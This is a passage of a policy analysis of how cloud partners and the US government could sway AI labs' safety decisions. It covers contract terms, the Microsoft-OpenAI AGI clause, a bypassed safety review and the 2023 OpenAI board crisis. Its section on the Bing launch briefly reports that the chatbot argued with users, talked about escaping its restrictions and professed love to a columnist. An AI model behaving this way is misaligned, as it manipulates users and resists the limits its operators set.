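Under an exception in the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could give US national security agencies access to its models on any cloud, so Microsoft could no longer control that access.

By early 2026 even Microsoft's remaining exclusivity was hard to defend. Amazon was about to become a large investor in OpenAI, which planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). A few weeks later Microsoft agreed to give up the exclusivity. Because it also profits from OpenAI's success, it may have judged that it would do better by trading away its contractual right than by going to court over it.

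A parity clause, which requires a lab to treat its cloud partner's customers no worse than its own, affects safety decisions more directly. One cloud company told the FTC that its "core ask" was to receive models and updates when they came out elsewhere. In at least one partnership, the lab could not launch a new model on its own service before it was on its partner's cloud, and could not keep substantially better models for itself.

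Such a clause could hinder a cautious release. Suppose a lab wants to offer a new model only through its own service for the first month, so that its staff can watch for misuse and adjust the safeguards daily. Under a parity clause, it must also launch on the partner's cloud unless it can persuade the partner to wait. A closed trial with a few organisations might not count as a launch, but that would depend on wording the FTC didn't publish. The lab could still decide not to release the model at all.

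In its April 2026 announcement, *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI agreed to keep launching its products on Azure before other clouds, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" provide what a product needs. Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling. The full contract presumably makes clear what happens if Microsoft could support a model but prefers not to. If it doesn't, Microsoft might be able to delay a launch by being slow to support the model.

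### Revenue shares and conditions on funding

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), and since April 2026 a cap of undisclosed size has limited the total. In some partnerships the FTC's staff studied, the cloud company also received a share of the lab's revenue from direct sales to customers. A partner with a revenue share loses money whenever a safeguard drives customers away or a release is delayed, wherever those customers would have bought the model. The revenue share gives the partner a reason to complain about such decisions but no power to overrule the lab.

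Conditions on future funding work in much the same way. An extra three months of safety testing could make Anthropic miss the revenue targets attached to Google's promised investment and delay some of that money. Outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to missing the targets, because it blacked them out in the contracts it filed. Rijo found that it also blacked out the units of capacity that trigger Amazon's payments. Broadcom's notes carry a penalty rate of 13% instead of 9% if they are issued during what the agreement calls a Breach Period, which adds $40 million a year for each $1 billion borrowed at that rate.

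### Who declares artificial general intelligence?

For several years, Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when it had been built. By declaring its most powerful model to be AGI, the board could have kept it from OpenAI's largest investor. No other known term gave a lab as strong a defence against a partner.

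The clause also gave both companies a financial interest in a scientific judgement. OpenAI could escape its obligations by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft had reason to dispute even an honest declaration. In late 2024 the press reported that the companies had privately tied the definition of AGI to OpenAI's ability to generate about $100 billion in profit, a measure that has little to do with whether a system is safe to share.

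In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also limited the effects of a declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run to 2032 and include models built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". A verified declaration would still end the revenue share and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 in any case.

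On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Willison (2026) compared the two statements and concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Directions on Microsoft interpreted the change the same way. The quoted words apply only to payments, but Microsoft's main licence had already stopped depending on AGI in October 2025.

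A large sum of money no longer depends on whether OpenAI calls a system AGI, which makes an honest assessment easier. But calling a system AGI no longer lets OpenAI withhold it from Microsoft. If OpenAI built a model in 2030 that it thought too dangerous to share, it would have to rely on the safety guardrails in the contract or argue that the licence didn't cover that model. The October terms gave it some basis for that argument, since they classed models meant only for internal use or research as research methods, and Microsoft's rights to those end sooner.

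### Access to the model itself

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and can usually weaken its safeguards with some further training. A right to the weights is therefore different from a right to resell a service that the lab operates.

The FTC's staff found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, sometimes with a right to test or sell it. At least one partnership allowed staff from one company to work inside the other. One respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models.

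Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer in November 2023 that if OpenAI vanished, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." He said Microsoft also had the people, the computing and the data. The October 2025 terms confirmed that Microsoft's rights included model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is the clearest case in which a partner might get around a lab's safety decision. If OpenAI withdrew a model after finding that it helped people make weapons, Microsoft could still have a copy, machines to run it on and a licence to sell it. Whether Microsoft could lawfully keep selling the model would depend on the licence's terms for withdrawn models, which the companies haven't published. Microsoft also has some say over safeguards on its own cloud, where it applies its own content filters to OpenAI's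 models.

The licence became non-exclusive in April 2026, so OpenAI can offer similar rights to other companies, as PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal what actually changed* points out. Doing so would make OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but it would also add companies that might keep offering a model after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The FTC's staff didn't identify which other partnerships included such rights, so it is unclear whether Amazon or Google has comparable rights to Claude.

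### Usage policies and the right to suspend service

When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, it has to accept Anthropic's usage policy as well as Amazon's, so Amazon can add restrictions but cannot remove Anthropic's. Anthropic is also Amazon's customer, and has to follow any terms in its own contract on acceptable use of Amazon's machines.

Cloud companies usually reserve the right to suspend a customer that breaks their rules or creates a legal or security risk. Older versions of Amazon's standard customer agreement also let Amazon end service immediately to comply with the law or with requests from government bodies. Large customers negotiate their own terms, and a lab spending more than $100 billion would surely try to remove such a clause. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, including a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Rijo's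 list of the exhibits mentions no cloud services contract, which would contain the suspension terms.

### SpaceX's right to take its computers back

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX show how much leverage an ordinary exit clause can give a supplier. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's prospectus of 12 June described a larger deal, for about 325,000 chips at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. After the first three months, either company could leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculated that the deal was worth between $43.75 billion and $46.25 billion over its full term.

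In late May, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described a much shorter lease of 180 days with a mutual 90-day notice period. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, that it would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", and that it might need the capacity back if computing became scarce. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated this as contradicting the three-year deal. It took Musk to mean that neither side could give notice until 180 days had passed, which would make the lease last at least 270 days.

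The two accounts can be reconciled. Three months without a right to leave, followed by 90 days' notice, comes to about 180 days. On that reading, Musk gave the deal's minimum length and the prospectus gave its maximum. Anthropic could count on roughly six months of computing, worth at most $7.5 billion, out of a deal that many reports had valued at about $45 billion.

In a letter to the US securities regulator on 1 June, SpaceX explained why it had not filed the contracts, which it would have had to do if its business depended on them substantially. It argued that the exit clause let either side leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and that it could easily find other customers for the chips. Companies have good reason to be careful in such letters, so this one is better evidence than a social media post. The letter also makes a threat by SpaceX to leave more believable, because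 it told the regulator that leaving would do it little harm.

Musk has also said publicly that SpaceX could reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Suppliers rarely claim a say over a lab's safety so directly. But the terms the two companies have disclosed, as Cape Fear Advisors sets them out, cover price, length and notice, with no condition about harm. The full contracts might contain one. If they do, it would matter a great deal who decides what counts as harm, because Musk also owns much of a competing lab and has called Anthropic "Misanthropic".

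Once SpaceX can use the exit clause, it hardly needs a condition about harm. It can give notice because it dislikes a safety policy, has a better offer from another customer or has received a request from an official, all without giving a reason. A harm clause would matter if it let SpaceX cut off the service immediately, or during a period when neither side may give notice.

The companies are in such a period now. By October they had amended the agreements, adding capacity and postponing the earliest notice dates to January and March 2027. SpaceX therefore cannot use the ordinary exit clause to take back any capacity before about early April, or all of it before the end of May. Either company may have wanted the delay, since it gave Anthropic some security and SpaceX guaranteed income.

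The clause also gives Anthropic power over SpaceX. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) predicts that Anthropic will give up SpaceX's capacity first, because it is expensive and Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with its own leased machines. If Anthropic is already preparing to leave, SpaceX will have less leverage over it each month.

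SpaceX is the only supplier Anthropic names whose service either side can end on 90 days' notice. Other contracts are also uncertain, because about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or regulatory approval. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027, so the uncertainty mostly affects its future capacity.

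### Which rights amount to control?

No known contract term lets a cloud company order Anthropic or OpenAI to release a model, withdraw it everywhere or change its safeguards. Some terms let a partner make narrower decisions on its own.

| Right | What the partner can decide alone | What stays with the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic | Whether to sell them | Directors, releases and safeguards |
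| Observer seat, consultation, advance notice | Nothing | The whole decision |
| Consent to a restructuring | Whether the restructuring goes ahead | Safety policy, unless the lab trades it for consent |
| Parity or first release | Whether to waive its place in the order of release | Whether to release at all |
| Revenue share, conditions on funding | Whether to defer some payments | The decision, at a higher cost |
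| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | How to use them, within unpublished limits | The versions OpenAI runs itself |
| Cloud usage policy | Extra bans on its own platform | What the lab allows elsewhere |
| SpaceX's exit clause | Whether to keep supplying after the notice period | How to respond to the loss |

Microsoft's licence comes closest to formal control over a safety decision, because it could let Microsoft keep a model in use after OpenAI had withdrawn it. SpaceX's exit clause gives it formal control only over its own machines. Over Anthropic's policies it has just bargaining power, though that could be considerable while replacement chips are scarce. Amazon and Google own far more of Anthropic than SpaceX does, but their shares give them less leverage than SpaceX gets from its short notice period. An official who wanted to pressure Anthropic through Amazon or Google would have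 to get them to use their computing, their sales channels or the money they have promised as leverage.

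## Have commercial partners changed a lab's safety decisions without a government behind them?

If a cloud company cannot change a lab's safety decisions for its own commercial reasons, it is unlikely to be able to do so for a government official. Most of the evidence concerns Microsoft and OpenAI, because a lawsuit Elon Musk brought against both companies made many private messages public and put executives from both under oath. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, claimed that it had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich its insiders and Microsoft. He lost the case in 2026, KQED reported. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents from the case, cautions that Musk's side selected them to support its claims. If anything, the documents probably overstate Microsoft's influence.

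### A safety promise and a merger veto

The terms of Microsoft's first large investment in OpenAI, in 2019, conflicted with one of the lab's safety promises. OpenAI's charter said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, had pushed for this clause. According to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation for The New Yorker, Amodei put it at the top of a list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman does not remember this.

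Amodei now runs a rival company, but his word isn't the only evidence for the veto. GeekWire describes an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that lists mergers among the decisions needing investors' approval. Votes depended on how much each investor had contributed, and Microsoft had put in 85% of the money.

The veto weakened the promise, because OpenAI could no longer merge into a safer competitor without Microsoft's consent. It could still have stopped competing and lent out its researchers. The veto was an ordinary consent right, and neither account suggests that Microsoft intended to weaken the charter.

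Microsoft also pressed OpenAI to earn more. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in 2022 that the goal people at the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. She added that Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wanted to see that figure before making the next investment of up to $10 billion. This is secondhand evidence of what Microsoft wanted, and Altman may have exaggerated to motivate people. The texts between Altman and Nadella are firmer evidence. In January 2023 Altman asked when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best".

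In GeekWire's account of the documents, Microsoft pressed OpenAI about revenue and timing. The account includes no message in which Microsoft asked OpenAI to weaken a safeguard or skip a test. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did write to the lab's directors after the release of GPT-4 that the company was putting products and revenue first and safety third. Microsoft's demands plausibly contributed to these priorities, but that is an inference, and ChatGPT's popularity and the race with Google pushed OpenAI in the same direction.

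### A joint safety board and the test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft says they agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product, and that they reviewed GPT-4 this way. The arrangement gave Microsoft a formal part in OpenAI's safety decisions and was meant to add caution.

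By December 2022, however, Microsoft had tried out an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without completing the review. At a meeting that month, Altman assured OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey, reports that the panel had approved one of the three. The directors found out about the test by accident, when an employee stopped another director, Tasha McCauley, as she was leaving the meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings.

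Microsoft changed its account of the Indian tests. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature, based on earlier models, in India in late 2020. A spokesperson, Frank Shaw, later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft then confirmed that they had, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. If so, Microsoft knowingly overrode its partner, but the evidence that OpenAI gave this advice is much weaker than the evidence that the test took place.

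Microsoft bypassed the review in this case without getting OpenAI to change a safety decision. It could do so because it already had the model. A lab that shares a model before the review is finished has to trust its partner to wait, and Microsoft seems to have faced no consequences for not waiting. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said the incident was "completely ignored". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists it among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman in 2023, so the main consequence fell on OpenAI's chief executive.

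OpenAI could also be careless about the safety board without Microsoft's involvement. Before the release of GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, Altman apparently told Murati that the model didn't need safety approval, citing OpenAI's top lawyer, Jason Kwon. When Murati checked, Kwon replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Murati later testified that Altman had not been truthful with her about whether a new model needed the board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the GPT-4 Turbo matter was "not a big deal".

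### The Bing launch

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on an unfinished version of GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Within days, users posted conversations in which the chatbot argued with them or talked about escaping its restrictions. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations.

A few months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training. Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, as Neowin notes, so it is hard to know who gave the warning or how strongly. It may have been a formal objection from OpenAI or an engineer's suggestion on a call.

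Microsoft had some evidence of its own that the chatbot was not ready. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently run into its bad behaviour months earlier. A Microsoft manager tweeted that the chatbot had been running in several markets for a year without complaints, then admitted that his team had missed some. That sounds more like poor monitoring than a decision to accept a known risk.

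Microsoft decided to launch, and OpenAI appears only to have advised it. As in India, Microsoft didn't need to persuade the lab of anything.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, sent three other directors about seventy pages of internal messages and notes alleging that Altman had misled colleagues and directors, including about safety procedures. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that the four directors voted unanimously to remove him.

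On Friday 17 November, Murati, the chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott at Microsoft to warn them, only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat and resigned within hours, and several researchers followed. Thrive, a venture capital firm, had been about to invest at a valuation of $86 billion, in a deal that would have let many employees sell shares worth millions. It put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back.

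Nadella texted Altman early on Saturday that he had "one idea". By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. They planned to file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft put the cost of taking on the whole OpenAI team at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they would give up.

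On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Murati texted Altman that she hoped "Satya can help undo this", according to AIChief. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

By Monday, a letter demanding Altman's return was circulating at OpenAI. A majority of employees eventually threatened to leave, and even Murati signed. Nadella said on Monday that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*).

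Altman spent much of Tuesday texting with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about who should sit on a new board. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, while Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted to fire Altman, kept his. Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board. The departing directors had insisted on an investigation into Altman's conduct, which produced no written report, according to Tech Brew.

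### Who brought Altman back?

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, and its main tool was offering jobs. In GeekWire's account of the messages, it never threatened to withhold computing or money. Such a threat would have endangered Microsoft's own business. GeekWire reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI".

Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors, making the employees' threat to leave much more credible and so giving Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Her testimony is good evidence that the offer mattered, because she was one of the directors making the decision, but she also has some reason to emphasise outside pressure, because she lost the fight.

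The employee revolt began before Microsoft made its offer public. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Thrive had already given the staff a large financial reason to want Altman back. The staff also had other places to go. Nadella was worried that Altman or members of his team would join a rival such as Google or start a competing company (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. Murati gave a similar reason for backing Altman's return, despite her complaints about him.

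Microsoft's offer strengthened the employees' position, but the inference that Microsoft decided the outcome is not very strong. Without the offer, the directors might have held out longer, but they would still have faced mass resignations and the loss of Thrive's investment.

The offer was also powerful because the employees wanted the same thing as Microsoft. Job offers would not help a cloud company get a usage ban lifted on an official's behalf if the lab's staff supported the ban.

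Microsoft's influence over the new board is better documented, but it had limits. The full messages, which GeekWire published after the court received them as evidence, show Scott giving a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella testified that he opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, but Summers got a seat even though Smith had called him "too risky". Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, became a director later.

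Musk's lawyers presented this as Microsoft picking the directors of a charity. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Microsoft's objections were not binding, but they carried weight because Altman was negotiating his own return and had asked whether the company could "live with" his proposed board. It is unclear whether the old directors would have accepted Greene or Gordon if Microsoft had not objected.

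Firing a chief executive affects who makes later safety decisions, though it is not a safety decision in the sense used here. Two of the directors who left had been pressing Altman about safety reviews. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem and had wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. Altman has since acknowledged at the trial that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", according to California Insider. A board that has seen this may be slower to confront management over a risky release. That would be a lasting effect on safety, but the evidence for it is indirect.

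### Requests for caution, and refusals

Cloud companies sometimes want more caution than the lab does. In August 2025 Microsoft gave customers only a limited preview of Grok 4, xAI's latest model, instead of a full launch on Azure, although it had moved quickly to add new models earlier that year. *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025) attributed this to earlier controversies over Grok. Microsoft's decision applied only to its own platform. xAI went on offering Grok 4 through its own services, and there is no sign that it changed its own safety decisions in response. Amazon's warning about two Anthropic models in June 2026 had a much larger effect, but only because the government acted on it.

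OpenAI has turned down a cloud company's terms as well. In 2016 it ran its research on Amazon's cloud, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. Altman disliked the terms Amazon wanted for a new contract, especially the marketing commitments, and moved OpenAI to Microsoft. The following year OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives decided the servers would cost too much, and OpenAI went to Google.

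Neither dispute was about safety, but in both, OpenAI could ignore a supplier's wishes because another supplier wanted its business and had enough machines. Finding another supplier was easier when a big request was for 10,000 servers than it is now that labs order gigawatts of capacity.

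## What can a government threaten or require of a cloud company?

An official who wants to influence a lab through its cloud company first needs leverage over that company. The US government has at least seven sources of such leverage.

| Hold | Who decides | How fast it acts | Can officials aim it at one company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal cloud contracts | The agency that buys the service | Weeks to cancel, months or years to rebid | Yes |
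| Security authorisation | Agencies, under common federal rules | Months to grant, less to suspend | Yes, with a security reason |
| Export licences for chips | The Commerce Department and the White House | Days for a new rule, weeks or months for a licence | Yes, licence by licence |
| Defense Production Act | The president | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Emergency economic powers | The president | Days | Only where a foreign party is involved |
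| Power and land permits | Mostly states, localities and utilities | Months or years | Yes, site by site |
| Tariffs | The president | Months to impose, days to change | Mainly through exemptions |

Antitrust enforcement and the statutes on supply-chain risk give officials further holds, under separate bodies of law.

### Federal contracts

The Pentagon buys cloud computing through a joint contract called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as suppliers (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). The contract has a ceiling of $9 billion, but the companies earn money only when they win individual orders. DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, put those orders at more than $3 billion when it reported plans for a successor contract. The Pentagon could punish one of the four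 companies without cancelling anything, by steering new orders to the other three or writing the successor contract's requirements to suit them.

In 2019 the Pentagon awarded an earlier cloud contract, worth up to $10 billion, to Microsoft alone. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility toward it had improperly influenced the decision. The Pentagon dropped that contract in 2021 and replaced it with the joint contract.

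The government can cancel existing work quickly because it can end most contracts for its own convenience. GovWin's *The Impact of DOGE on the Federal Cloud Market* counted 389 cloud-related contracts that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had cancelled by the end of July 2025. The cancellations peaked in April, about three months after the office opened.

Agencies also depend on their suppliers, which makes some threats less believable. In 2026 the Missile Defense Agency gave Amazon, the only bidder, an order worth $398 million over two and a half years, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). The Air Force awarded Amazon another $581 million, without competition, for work to December 2028, according to EnvZone's *Amazon Web Services Secures $581.3M Air Force Cloud One Program Contract*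 (2026). If the military cancelled either, it would have to move working systems to another supplier.

Amazon's earnings from the federal government are hard to determine. Washington Technology's *2026 Top 100* (2026), a ranking of federal contractors, credits the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), with $333.3 million in the year to September 2025, including $277.5 million from defence. The total would be about 0.2% of AWS's current annual sales rate of $184 billion (Amazon, 2026).

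Amazon's true figure is almost certainly higher. The ranking omits all subcontracts and nearly all intelligence spending, which is classified, according to Washington Technology's *How we got our Top 100 numbers* (2026). The research firm TBR's *U.S. Federal Cloud Ecosystem Report* estimated the whole federal cloud market at $20 billion to $21 billion in fiscal 2025. Amazon's $333 million would be less than 2% of that, which is hard to believe of the largest cloud company. Other sellers account for some of the gap. GovWin's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* (2026) found that small businesses took $4.4 billion, mostly by selling software subscriptions, and part of that software presumably runs on the hyperscalers' machines.

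Amazon evidently expects its federal business to grow. It plans to invest $50 billion in cloud regions for government work, including Secret and Top Secret regions, and has promised agencies up to $1 billion in credits, according to Wash100's *David Levy* (2026). Data centres built for secret work have few other possible customers, so the investment will make Amazon more vulnerable to government pressure than its current federal sales suggest.

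Security authorisation gives the government more leverage over a cloud company than any single contract does. A cloud service generally has to pass a review under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, before agencies can put their data on it, and the Pentagon adds further requirements. Suspending an authorisation could stop sales to many agencies at once. But officials would need a security finding to justify the suspension, and it would first hurt the agencies already using the service.

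### Export licences

Hyperscalers build data centres all over the world and fill them with American-designed chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which of those chips need an export licence and who gets one.

Until recently, export rules restricted renting out the chips much less than shipping them. The law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing cloud computing was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if it could not have bought them.

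A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed this gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

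The rule lets officials grant or refuse licences and decide whether to pursue companies over earlier deployments. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of those deployments, so a cloud company may face enforcement for business it had thought lawful. US hyperscalers get some relief, because a new licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand excludes qualifying users with US headquarters, as long as the exporter reports the transaction.

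The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act quickly. In its November 2026 notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), it cited its legal power to change export controls without prior notice and comment. The notice extended the suspension of a different rule, on affiliates of blacklisted companies, by only two months, so exporters have to plan for a control that might return in January.

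Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that average export licence processing slowed during the first year and a half of the second Trump administration, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown. A company waiting for a licence could not easily tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary backlog.

BIS does not always write the rules it issues. It announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. The government's leverage could also have become much greater. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported in March that Commerce had dropped a draft requiring US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world.

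### Emergency powers, permits and tariffs

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other orders. It also lets the government demand information about industrial capacity. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act to make companies report very large computing clusters. In principle, a priority order could shift computing capacity from a lab to a defence customer. The order would not change the lab's usage policy, but the lab might offer to change it to get the capacity back. Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically.

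The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president control transactions with foreign persons after declaring a national emergency. Officials could use it to stop a cloud company from serving a Chinese lab. They could not simply use it to stop Amazon from serving Anthropic, because both are American companies, although an order could cover Anthropic's foreign customers or investors.

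Permits matter to cloud companies because their data centres cannot run without electricity, but the White House controls only some permits. Local governments decide most land use, while state regulators and utilities decide much about power supply. Federal agencies have a say over federal land, some environmental permits and parts of the electricity grid. A president could therefore speed up a favoured project on federal land more easily than block a disfavoured one on private land.

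Tariffs could cost a cloud company far more than losing contracts would. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely for AI data centres (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If half of that went on imported equipment (a share assumed for illustration), a 10% tariff would cost Amazon $11 billion a year. A general tariff would also hit Amazon's competitors, so it makes a poor threat against one company. Exemptions are more useful because officials can grant them to some importers and refuse them to others.

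### Would it pay Amazon to give in?

Suppose an official asks Amazon to press Anthropic over a safety decision. Refusing raises the chance of punishment by p, and the punishment would cost Amazon L in profit. Pressing Anthropic would cost Amazon C, mainly by reducing the value of its shares in the lab. Giving in makes financial sense only if p × L is greater than C.

The table calculates L for three threats of increasing size, each lasting five years. The first is the loss of all $333 million a year in reported federal contracts. The second is the loss of $7 billion a year, which assumes that Amazon has a third of the federal cloud market (a deliberately generous guess). The third is a campaign of withheld licences, tariffs and delayed permits that keeps AWS's sales 10% below their current level. The table multiplies the lost sales by AWS's operating margin, which S&P Global (2026) put at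 39.4% in the second quarter of 2026.

The table uses two values for C, $2.4 billion and $23.9 billion, which are falls of 1% and 10% in Amazon's $238.7 billion holding in Anthropic. The last two columns show how much refusal would have to raise the chance of punishment for giving in to be financially worthwhile.

| Threat | Profit lost over five years | If pressing Anthropic cuts its value by 1% | If it cuts its value by 10% |
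|---|---|---|---|
| All reported federal contracts | $0.7bn | Never pays | Never pays |
| A third of the federal cloud market | $13.8bn | 17 percentage points | Never pays |
| A tenth of AWS's sales | $36.2bn | 7 percentage points | 66 percentage points |

Procurement alone seems to give the government little leverage over Amazon. Amazon (2025) reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments in one quarter of 2025, about 28 times its reported federal contract revenue for a whole year. Threats to the rest of AWS could be more effective. Even a modest chance of losing a tenth of AWS's sales could justify a quiet measure that barely hurt Anthropic, such as delivering chips late. The threat would have to be much more convincing for Amazon to cut Anthropic off.

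The table leaves out what Anthropic pays Amazon for computing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers take new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it, so Amazon could probably rent the same machines to someone else. 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that Jassy also expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years. If that happens, Amazon's marketplace will depend less on Claude, and Amazon will have less to lose by pressing Anthropic.

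C may also be close to zero when the official wants looser rules. If Anthropic lifted a ban on some government use, it could earn more revenue, and Amazon's shares in Anthropic could rise in value. Amazon would lose money mainly if Anthropic refused and Amazon had to carry out its threat. But getting a profitable model withdrawn would cost Amazon money even if Anthropic agreed at once.

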